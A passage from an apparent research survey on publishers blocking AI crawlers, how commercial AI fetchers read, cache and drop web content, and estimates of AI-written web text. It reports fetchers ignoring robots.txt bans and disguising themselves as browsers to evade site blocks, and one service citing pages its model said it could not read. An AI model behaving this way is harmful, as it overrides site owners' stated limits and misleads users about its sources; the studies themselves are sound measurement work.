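In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results, the share of news sites that barred GPTBot depended on how the sites were chosen. It was a little over 14% among sites that Cloudflare classes as news and politics, and 34.2% among outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses the accuracy and political leaning of news sources.

A longer list of crawlers also produces a higher figure. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked for rules against 63 AI programs and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one, while 52.5% barred GPTBot. A headline that 60% of such sites "block AI" can therefore be true even if a large minority do not bar a given agent.

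Some servers refuse requests for robots.txt, so researchers have to decide how to count those sites. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, then corrected this to 16.8% four days later, although no site had changed its rules in between. AnswerIndex had originally counted 715 sites as blocking every AI program because their servers answered the request for robots.txt with an "unauthorised" or "forbidden" error code.

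Under the robots.txt standard, by contrast, a crawler that gets such an error may treat the site as having no rules. AnswerIndex now excludes the 715 sites. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the last row applies the standard literally.

| Treatment of the 715 sites | Sites barring GPTBot | Sites in the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as blocking (original) | 1,785 | 7,083 | 25.2% |
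| Leave them out (corrected) | 1,070 | 6,368 | 16.8% |
| Count them as open | 1,070 | 7,083 | 15.1% |

The correction has an even larger effect on the figure for OpenAI's search crawler, which fell from 16.2% to 6.7%. More than 60% of the sites that had seemed to block it had only refused to show their file.

The corrected number is a better measure of what owners have written in their rules, but it may not be a better measure of what an agent can read, because a server that refuses to send robots.txt may refuse to send articles too. In the six days before the count, 27 sites that had been serving the file began refusing it, including the medical publisher BMJ, the French newspaper Les Echos and India Today. The corrected method leaves these sites out of the total, so a publisher that replaces a written rule with a real block would make the web look slightly more open. However, these servers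 may have refused only AnswerIndex's program and still admit OpenAI's.

### Reputable news sites close more often

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues began with 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual and credible, and 710 that it rates as questionable or conspiratorial with low factual accuracy. They downloaded robots.txt files from seven locations around the world. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI program from the whole site, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a robots.txt file. Across all working sites, with or without the file, the shares were about 58% for reputable sites and 7% for misinformation sites.

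Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found nearly the same contrast for GPTBot alone. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred it, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. But both studies took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any bias in its judgements would affect both. Its coverage also leans heavily towards English-language sites.

Popularity does not fully explain the difference, because it persists among less visited sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test whether an outlet's size or business model explains it. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has a reason to protect its text, while a site that exists to spread a message may welcome AI crawlers.

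Reputable and misinformation sites differ much less in how often their servers actually refuse AI crawlers. The researchers requested each site's homepage under an ordinary name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of the sites that answered the ordinary request, 24.8% of the reputable ones and 25.6% of the misinformation ones refused ClaudeBot. For Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Among sites that refused both crawlers, nearly half of the reputable ones had also barred both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites. Perhaps a hosting or security company set many of those blocks without the owner giving AI much thought.

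The gap between 60% and 9% therefore describes stated rules, and it probably overstates the difference in what a crawler can fetch. The server test is also limited, because the researchers used the crawlers' names but not their internet addresses. A site that checks addresses might treat the real ClaudeBot differently.

Still, a gap of even half that size would matter more to an agent than the average rate of blocking. Suppose a search on a disputed subject finds 100 pages, 80 from reputable sites and 20 from misinformation sites. If 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites block the agent's fetcher, 44 reputable pages and 19 unreliable ones remain, and the unreliable share rises from 20% to 30%. If 37 pages had been blocked at random instead, the agent would also have had fewer pages, but in about the same mix as before.

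The percentages in this example are close to the shares of sites with rules against ChatGPT-User in May 2025. The example assumes that the fetcher obeys those rules, which OpenAI does not promise, and that the search engine does not favour reputable sites. A good ranking could undo much of the shift if enough reputable pages on the subject remain open.

Training data shows hints of a similar shift. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text. The share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan outlets on both the left and the right rose. Robots.txt rules may have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from other changes in what people published and what the crawler collected. The collection's educational quality did not fall, even though more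 than 20% of the text in an older educational subset came from domains that have since barred the crawler. This evidence concerns a model's stored knowledge, not the pages an agent finds.

### Barring every bot by default

Until recently, publishers that wanted to keep AI programs out usually listed them by name. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, now lists more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers name only a fraction of them. Some large publishers therefore now bar every program they have not approved.

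Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that in May 2026 the Journal's owner, Dow Jones, began blocking bots by default and admitting only those on an approved list. The change covers all its consumer news sites, including Barron's and MarketWatch. The Journal's robots.txt allows more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three run by OpenAI. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, also reports that Reuters and Time had adopted approved lists by June. The magazine publisher People Inc. enforces its list with a network block. When it switched at the start of 2026, the number of bots it refused rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

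Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar all bots by default in robots.txt. But they include Reuters and the Journal, so they supply a much larger share of the original reporting. An agent may still find a Reuters story on the site of a newspaper that bought it, but may miss a later correction to the original.

Approved lists also require the developer of a new research agent to ask for access first, and a university group or a small company may not get an answer. Under the older approach, the agent could read a site until the owner noticed it. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had already found several outlets, including the Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, that allowed OpenAI's crawlers but barred those of other AI companies. Two equally capable agents could therefore give different answers about the same event if only one developer had a contract.

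### Lost clicks

Publishers used to accept crawlers because search engines sent readers back, and those readers saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. AI answers weaken that exchange, which Cloudflare measures by counting the pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends to a site. According to Chowdhury, the figure in mid-2026 was about 5 for Google, 190 for Perplexity, several hundred for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic.

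Anthropic's figure had been 286,000 in January 2025, so these ratios can change quickly. They also somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, because visits from phone and desktop apps often arrive without any record of their source, and training crawlers are not meant to send visitors at all. Cloudflare, which publishes the ratios, also sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers.

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in only 1%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits when there was no summary. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since Google may show them mainly for questions that need no further reading. *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later study that found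 a 0.9% click rate on AI summaries.

Publishers are losing enough traffic to affect what they can afford. The Keyword cites figures from the trade publication Press Gazette and the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google traffic to publishers fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Meanwhile, websites still have to serve bots. Known Agents found that bots accounted for about 34% of page views across more than 5,000 randomly chosen sites in autumn 2026, and that about 29% of those bots were AI-related.

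Shutting out a crawler does not bring readers back, however. Someone who asks an agent about a story that the Journal has closed to crawlers will probably get an answer based on another outlet. Blocking makes more sense as a way to bargain, and Dow Jones told Deck that its new rules signal to AI companies that they must negotiate for access.

### One opt-out from training, and what it leaves out

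Smaller publishers have little bargaining power, but a shared opt-out from AI training would at least save them from listing each crawler separately. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour one that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed that day to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. To use it, a site's owner adds a group headed `__usage_ai-training` to robots.txt and disallows whatever the companies should not train on.

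No company honours the rule yet. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google is aiming for early 2027. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing files do not count, even if they bar every crawler. An owner has to add the new group to express a preference. The rule also does not stop a crawler from collecting a page, because it covers only what a company does with the text afterwards.

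For research agents, the main omission in Kelley's proposal is retrieval. Its training opt-out has no matching preference for search or for the use of pages while a model is answering (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The standards group working on such preferences has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search but is still arguing about how to define other uses in answers. Kelley's proposal has no official standing in that group, though it could become a standard in practice if the largest companies adopt it.

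Google and Microsoft also plan to interpret the same rule differently. Google will treat the training opt-out as a block on Google-Extended, its existing AI control, unless the site has separate instructions for Google-Extended. That control covers both training and grounding, the two companies' term for giving a model retrieved pages as it answers. A site that wanted only to stay out of training could therefore disappear from answers in the Gemini app. Microsoft treats training and grounding separately and lets site owners set a grounding preference for each page. One option lets Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, use the page but keeps it out of the search services that Microsoft sells to other companies, so independent agents that rely on those services would lose access to it.

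Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes another control, a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, two features of ordinary Google search that write answers above or in place of the usual links. Google began testing it with some British site owners in June 2026, when the UK's competition authority had already made such a control compulsory, as PPC Land reports. The switch does not affect a site's ordinary ranking, but a site that uses it gets no visitors from the AI features. It also does not cover AI training, so an owner who objects to both uses has to refuse each separately.

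Few sites used earlier opt-outs such as the "noai" tag, a marker in a page's code that asks AI developers not to use the page. In 2025, fewer than 0.2% of the sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed carried it. Many owners seem to want AI systems to use their content. In November 2026, 1,129 of the top 10,000 sites published llms.txt, a file meant to guide AI systems to a site's content, while only about 430 barred OpenAI's search crawler.

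### Would payment reopen the web?

A licence gives one AI company access to one publisher's work, usually for a fixed sum. Such deals are worth negotiating for News Corp, but hardly for a weekly newspaper like Aldermere's. Charging for each page could in principle suit any site. Cloudflare began a private test of such a system, Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns a notice that payment is required, along with the price, and Cloudflare collects the money.

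A year later Cloudflare started turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content appears in an answer. It had concluded that the number of times a page is fetched is a poor guide to the page's value. Cloudflare described the new version as an experiment with two small search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. The original scheme was a private test that Cloudflare redesigned within a year, so it is weak evidence that paying by the page can work at scale.

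Chowdhury proposes an open alternative, a file called terms.txt in which a site sets separate prices for training, search and agents. Programs would sign their requests so that the server could verify who sent them. An agent could also prove that it was working for a subscriber and read what that person has already paid for, which would solve a problem with paywalls. So far the proposal is only a prototype, and it works only if AI companies choose to sign their requests.

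Payment could also narrow what agents read. One of Chowdhury's sample prices is one cent per request from an agent. At that price, opening 20 pages to check a claim would cost 20 cents, which is trivial for a lawyer's question but a lot for a free service that answers millions of questions. The service's developer would have a reason to make the agent open fewer pages or prefer free ones, and misinformation sites rarely restrict access. Pay Per Use lets agents read pages without charge, but it makes citing an original report more expensive than citing a free rewrite of it.

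Paid access should be compared with what would happen without payment, not with a web where everything is free and well funded. If Reuters would otherwise bar an agent altogether, charging for access widens it. If a newspaper would otherwise close because of lost clicks, payment may be the only reason its reports exist. Whether payment widens or narrows access overall depends on the prices and on whether small publishers and small developers can take part. So far, the large deals mostly help the largest publishers and AI companies.

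### Pages that vanish

Some pages become unreadable, for people as well as agents, because they no longer exist at their old address. This is called link rot. Of 12.8 million image links in one part of the collection that Lee and colleagues studied, 9.8 million still delivered an image, a loss of 23%. This figure can't be applied directly to the pages that agents cite, because images may disappear faster or slower than articles, and some of the links may have failed because sites refused the request.

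A page can also stay online for people while an agent loses the ability to check it. Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up* reports on one small project that had cited sources on 859 sites. In September 2026 the project's software checked each site's robots.txt to see whether it could read those sources again, and 90 sites, about one in ten, disallowed it. The sites were not chosen to be representative. An agent in the same position could not confirm that a page still supported its earlier answer.

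Web archives are the usual remedy. The largest, the non-profit Internet Archive, keeps dated copies of pages that anyone can open after the original has changed or gone. Publishers have started to block it too, because they fear AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead. The New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. were among the first. Techdirt reports that by May 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 US local news sites that limited the Archive's access. Five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners controlled many of them.

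Blocking the Internet Archive may do more lasting damage than blocking GPTBot, which an owner can undo at any time. If the Aldermere newspaper barred the Archive and then went out of business, its report on the swimming pool roof could disappear for both residents and agents. Researchers would also lose evidence. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues needed the Archive's old copies of robots.txt, going back to 2023, to measure the rise in blocking among reputable sites, because the current files don't show earlier rules.

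## What agents read of a page: tests with planted pages

Even when a page is open to agents, a failed fetch, a faulty conversion or an old copy can keep some of its text out of their answers. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these happened. To find out, Chen and colleagues published pages of their own and questioned commercial services about them.

### How the tests work

Each test page contained ordinary prose with codes hidden in it. Longer pages had five codes, spread from the start of the text to near the end. The server computed each code from a secret key, the page's identity, the code's position and the page's version, so a model could not guess it or know it from training. Most questions gave the page's address and asked for the code at one depth. The researchers logged every request to their two servers and tagged each address to identify the service that received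 it, so they could compare each service's answers with the requests made to its addresses.

| Code in the answer | New request in the log | What the service did |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | Fetched the page and used it |
| Current or old | No | Answered from a stored copy |
| Old | Yes | Fetched the new version but answered from the old one |
| None | Yes | Fetched the page but did not use that part of it |

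A service might also have saved its earlier answer rather than the page. The researchers ruled this out by asking for a different code the second time.

The researchers ran the tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026, mainly through APIs, which let developers build on a company's models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only on public pages, because Google's page-reading tool worked unreliably on the researchers' servers. They also typed questions into ten consumer apps using free accounts.

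This design isolates how agents handle a page, but makes the test less realistic. The questions named the page, so the agent never had to find it or choose it over others. In ordinary research, an agent that cannot read one page may find the same fact on another. The models were also mostly small, cheap ones. This affects the results on fetching less than those on understanding, because the software around the model fetches the pages, and all three companies reused a page fetched for one of their models to answer a question put to another.

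Most conditions had only a few runs, sometimes three. A behaviour that occurs half the time would appear in all three runs one time in eight, so "every time" does not necessarily mean "always". Both servers also had new web addresses, and the services may treat established sites differently.

### Which fetchers check robots.txt?

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. It kept the file for about an hour, so a new rule can take that long to work. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file. Chen and colleagues found no request from xAI's fetcher either, but they might have missed one, because it presents itself as an ordinary browser and they could not tag requests for robots.txt.

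The file on the test servers allowed every visitor, so no fetcher broke a rule. But a fetcher that never reads the rules can follow them only if another program passes them on, and evidence from sites with real prohibitions suggests that this does not happen at OpenAI.

The robots.txt standard was written for crawlers and does not mention fetches that a user triggers, which leaves room for OpenAI's argument that a person initiates these visits. The argument is strongest when someone pastes in an address and asks for a summary, which is much like opening the page in a browser. It is weaker for a research agent, which chooses most of the pages itself.

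*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) describes Cloudflare's tests on newly bought domains that barred all bots. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested robots.txt and then stopped. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from the programs its documentation describes as following the file, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

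The behaviour probably changed before the documentation did. Digiday cites figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, showing that 42% of ChatGPT-User's page requests in the last quarter of 2025 went to sites whose robots.txt barred it. Only 23 of the quarter's 92 days fell on or after 9 December, so if traffic was spread evenly, those days could account for at most 25% of requests.

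TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, show that ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name. Users' questions may never have led it to the other sites. TollBit and Cloudflare both sell publishers tools to control bots, so they benefit from evidence that bots ignore restrictions, but the tests by Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion for 2026.

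Some fetchers also hide who they are. Corral and colleagues found that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, requests came from another program posing as Chrome. When Cloudflare blocked that program too, Perplexity answered from other websites, with less detail. In the 2026 tests, xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, from 7,774 addresses on more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies and the rest from internet and phone providers. A site's owner therefore can't block such a fetcher by naming it in robots.txt or by refusing a short list of addresses.

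### The route through a search engine

An agent can also get a page's text from a search engine without contacting the site. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site showed different details to different visitors, so one crawler might read that someone named Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later named the city that a site had shown only to Google's crawler, its information must have come through Google.

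The researchers questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026 and recovered planted details from 18. Ten of the 18 repeated details that the sites had shown only to the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft or Brave. Claude's details came through Brave.

The researchers then took half of the sites offline and gave the other half a robots.txt file that barred every bot. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups, while DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning content from either. Crawlers had collected the text before the new rules existed, so this does not show that anyone disobeyed them. Seiden and colleagues did not test sites that had barred bots from the start.

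Site owners who close a page to fetchers do not quickly remove it from answers. Anthropic's fetcher may obey today's robots.txt while Claude still receives text that Brave collected last month. The agent can also use stored text to answer from a page that has gone offline, but then nobody can check the answer against the original.

### Text that disappears after the fetch

OpenAI's fetcher downloaded all eight kinds of file in the tests, but the model could use only HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF. For Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, the answers included a warning that the content type was unsupported. Anthropic's and xAI's services read all eight.

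OpenAI rejected files based on the label the server attached, not their contents. It accepted text labelled as plain text but rejected the same text labelled as Markdown. A council that publishes its spending as a CSV file could therefore be keeping that data out of ChatGPT's answers through a server setting.

The summary table in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* lists these rejections among losses that users do not learn about, but the detailed results contradict this. In a separate test on 299 public files, OpenAI's service failed to read 227, nearly all of them XML. The answer quoted the fetcher's error in 192 of those cases and passed on an error from the site in another 16, so a user would know to look elsewhere.

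All three services drop text that a page adds with JavaScript, and they give no warning. Chen and colleagues made pages with one code in ordinary text and four in scripts or in data blocks inside script tags. Each service returned only the first code. The services missed the other four even where the page's source contained them as readable text, so the conversion probably deletes everything inside script tags. An ordinary question would not expose the gap, because neither the model nor the user would know that text was missing.

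About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contain JSON-LD, a block of this kind that describes a page for search engines, often including its author and date. A search engine can therefore see an author or date that an agent misses. Many sites repeat those details in the visible text, though, so the 40% is not an estimate of how many pages lose facts.

xAI's service also read only about the first half megabyte of a page. On pages of one and two megabytes, it returned the codes before that point and none after it, although the server had sent the whole page each time. The median homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes, so the limit affects only unusually long pages, such as a full inquiry report on a single page. The answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

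OpenAI's and Anthropic's services found every code in pages of up to two megabytes, but they seem to have done it differently. The amount of text Anthropic charged for rose with page size, to about 760,000 tokens. The amount OpenAI charged for levelled off, which suggests that its model received selected passages rather than the whole page. Software can easily pick out an exact code, but it may have more trouble finding a caveat worded differently from the question. The tests did not cover that case.

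Tests on invented pages can't show how often such losses occur on the real web. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 public pages in October 2026 with a simple program that does not run scripts. About 60% of the requests returned status code 200, the server's code for success, but 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. Some contained only menus and a page frame, and others were a test for bots, an error notice or the site's homepage.

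The language model that sorted the responses was somewhat too strict. When Zhang had a second model review part of the sample, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. Zhang then labelled 60 of the reviewed pages by hand and, after discussing the disagreements, accepted the second model's classification of which pages were usable.

Together, these figures mean that only about 48% of the requests delivered the main content. Two-thirds of the pages were sources cited in an older set of questions and answers, and many of those links were dead, so an agent following fresh search results should do better. Zhang's program was also not any company's fetcher, but none of the three services that Chen and colleagues tested ran scripts either, so they probably receive many of the same empty frames.

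Loading each page in a full browser recovers some of the missing text, but the median load took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple program. Zhang found a faster remedy, which was to flag a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, had redirected to the homepage, or resembled what the site returned for a made-up address. These checks caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones, so much of this loss goes unnoticed only because the software doesn't check for it.

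People who check an agent's citations can make the same mistake. Zhang rechecked sources that had supported a claim in 2023, and 21.9% seemed no longer to support it. Excluding responses without usable content lowered the figure to 5.8%.

### Old copies and stored failures

Chen and colleagues measured how old the services' stored copies get by changing their own pages and asking the services about them again. They also asked for the current value of eight public counters, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. These counters only rise, so they could tell from each answer roughly when its value was current.

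| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text persisted after a test page changed | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more | Not tested |
| Typical delay on public counters | About 1 hour | About 11 hours | About 8 hours | Near zero |
| No new request after a broken page was repaired | About 25 minutes | Whole test, up to about 11 hours | Whole test for "not found" errors; other errors cleared promptly | Not tested |

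An eleven-hour delay is harmless for a question about the Roman Empire, but it matters for breaking news and most of all for corrections, because the outdated page still contains the error.

Even after OpenAI's fetcher had collected the updated page, about 60% of the answers still quoted the old version. These answers also used fewer tokens, as if the model had not read a new page. The researchers suggest that the model answers from the stored copy while the fetch refreshes it for the next question, but they could not see inside the system. If they are right, the first person to ask after a page is corrected still gets the old text.

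Sites can use a standard header, Cache-Control, to state how long others may reuse a stored copy of a page. The researchers tried 19 settings, and OpenAI's and xAI's services ignored them all. Anthropic's did too until mid-October 2026, when it began fetching test pages marked "no-store" again for every question. Even then, it answered most questions about one public counter marked "no-store" from a copy more than ten days old. The change came during the study, so some other results may already be out of date.

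The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs also reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another in every completed trial. The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant did the same, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time. Sharing fetched pages reduces traffic to websites somewhat, and the researchers found no case of one customer receiving a page personalised for another. But two people who use the same service to check each other's answers may be relying on the same old copy.

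Services store errors as well as pages. Anthropic's fetcher rarely retried after an error, and in the tests its service kept reporting repaired pages as broken for as long as the researchers kept asking. If the Aldermere newspaper's server failed for one minute just as someone asked Claude about the swimming pool, Claude could be unable to read the newspaper's report for most of a day. OpenAI's fetcher retried server errors several times, but even after it had fetched a repaired page, 70% of the answers still repeated the original error.

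### Fetch times and error codes

A developer can catch some of these problems if the service reports what its fetcher did. Anthropic's API returns the time of each fetch, the text it retrieved and, if the fetch failed, an error code that distinguishes a site the tool isn't allowed to open from a page it couldn't reach. Newer versions also let the developer require a fresh copy. Google's API reports success or failure and has separate labels for paywalled and unsafe pages, but gives no cause for other errors. Chen and colleagues found no fetch times or error codes from OpenAI or xAI, whose models they mostly reached through an intermediary, OpenRouter. No service showed the person reading the answer how old a copy was.

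Researchers asked each service to quote from 90 homepages that change often, once at the normal address and once at an altered address that forced a new fetch. For OpenAI, 10 answers looked outdated, but in 9 other cases only the answer from the new fetch failed to match the page, so misquotation could explain the whole result. Without a fetch time, the researchers could not always tell an outdated answer from a wrong one. Anthropic's fetch times showed that 65% of the copies its service used at the normal address were more than an hour old, and 7% were more than a week old.

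A citation did not reliably show that the model had read the page. In the same test, xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% of answers in which the model wrote that it could not read the page.

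## How much web text is written by AI? Surveys with detectors

A web page that an agent reads may be AI-written, and such pages rarely include a disclosure. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked through 200 pages that software had marked as likely AI-written and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them. Surveys of the web therefore rely on detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model produced it.

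Three shares of AI-written pages matter for agents: the share among all available pages (the pool share), among the pages an agent retrieves (the exposure share), and among the pages its answer cites (the citation share). If a search engine ranks AI-written pages low, the exposure share will be smaller than the pool share. Researchers can estimate the pool share from a web archive and the citation share from finished answers, but the exposure share is harder to estimate because outsiders rarely see everything an agent retrieved.

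### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it does not flag, so a detector with a specificity of 0.97 wrongly flags 3% of human-written texts.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are AI-written. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 180 of them. If its specificity is 0.97, it also flags 24 of the 800 human-written pages. The total of 204 is close to the true number because the 24 false positives roughly offset the 20 missed pages. If its specificity is 0.90, it flags 80 human-written pages, and the total of 260 overstates the true number by 30%.

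In general, if p is the true share and q is the share flagged, then q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Solving for p gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 27% of the pages in a survey, the true share of AI-written pages depends on the detector's specificity. With a specificity of 0.97, the true share is 0.24 / 0.87, or about 28%. With a specificity of 0.90, it is 0.17 / 0.80, or about 21%. Researchers can't work out the error rates from the flagged share, so they have to measure them separately. The correction also works only for totals and doesn't identify which flagged pages are mistakes.

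Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. Researchers can run the detector on pages from before capable language models existed, where nearly every flag is an error. To measure sensitivity, they need texts that are known to be AI-written and resemble what people publish. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on 200 texts they had generated with recent models, and it flagged them all. On 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31%. A few of those articles may have had human authors, which would make the detector look worse than it is. Even so, tests on raw chatbot output probably overstate how much AI-written text a detector will catch on the web.

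### A quarter of crawlable pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, made between January 2019 and August 2026. It used a broad definition of AI-written, counting any page whose text a language model had generated or revised. By that definition, an estimated 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot were AI-written. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

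The study ran an open version of Pangram on every page. On pages containing English, it also ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. It used thirty snapshots from before 2022, when ChatGPT didn't yet exist, to measure how often each detector wrongly flagged pages as AI-written. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language, so uncorrected results would overstate the amount of AI-written text, especially on bilingual pages. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so site templates may have triggered them more often than the prose did.

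The team also had to exclude some of the labelled texts that researchers use to measure sensitivity, because Open Pangram's developers had trained the detector on them. Leaving them out lowered the detector's measured sensitivity to AI-generated English from 0.90 to about 0.73. With the higher figure, the team would have underestimated the AI-written share by roughly a fifth.

Visokay and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that estimates the error rates and the AI-written share together, instead of putting one pair of error rates into the formula. The model allows specificity to differ by language, page length and type of site. Its 95% credible interval for the AI-written share is 22.9% to 24.4%, meaning that the true share has a 95% chance of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right.

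The estimate depends heavily on Visokay and colleagues' assumption that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Nobody knows which pages in recent snapshots have human authors, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI-written text or more false alarms. Fifteen versions of the model that kept the assumption put the August 2026 share between 22.3% and 24.2%. When the researchers let the false-alarm rate drift continuously in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data fitted both approaches about equally well.

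Binoculars, the second detector, performed close to chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on open Pangram.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) gives better evidence that the rise is real. It compares results from Pangram's open and commercial detectors on the same 62,370 pages. The commercial detector flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, but both detectors showed similar increases afterwards. If false positives specific to the open detector had caused the increase, the two sets of results should have diverged. Both detectors could still share a fault, since the same company makes them.

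AI-written text is much less common on sites that many important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the other sites that link to a site. AI-written pages made up 11.6% of the top group, which consists of a few hundred sites, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. They made up 27.5% of the bottom group, which contains 90% of sites. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of web address. The share was also higher on .com sites (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov sites (about 6%).

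An agent whose search engine favours well-linked sites may therefore see a smaller share of AI-written text than the overall 24%. The benefit is smaller for a question like the one about Aldermere's swimming pool, because the relevant pages are mostly on small local sites.

Common Crawl also misses pages behind logins and on sites that block its crawler. Some of the increase may therefore come from publishers of human-written pages blocking it, but Visokay and colleagues did not measure how much.

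### New articles and old pages

Graphite, which sells search marketing, has published a much higher figure. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's finding that AI now writes about as many new articles as people do. Graphite ran each article through three detectors and counted it as primarily AI-generated only if most of its text seemed AI-written or AI-assisted. According to Visokay and colleagues, the AI share Graphite measured had been roughly level since early 2025.

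An earlier round of the research, covering 65,000 articles, led to contradictory headlines. TechRadar published *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, while Axios published *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). TechRadar's headline is about the whole internet, but the research counted only new articles.

The AI-written share of all web pages (the stock) lags behind the share of new articles (the flow). Suppose the web has 1,000 human-written pages and gains 200 pages a year, half of the new ones AI-written. After one year, 100 of 1,200 pages are AI-written, or 8%. After three years, 300 of 1,600 are, or 19%. The share approaches 50% only once the older pages are a small minority or have disappeared.

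Graphite also counted only articles, whereas Common Crawl contains shop listings, company homepages, forum threads and much else. Articles are probably easier to mass-produce with a language model than most of these, which would make the AI-written share higher among articles.

For the Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Open Pangram flagged 10% of all pages in the July 2026 sample, but 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date that software can read, so the 35% may not apply to undated pages.

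In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed only new pages. They sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran a commercial version of Pangram on the longest paragraph of each. By the end of that period, about 35% of new pages were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

| Source | What it counted | Date | AI-written share |
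|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages in all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English-language pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
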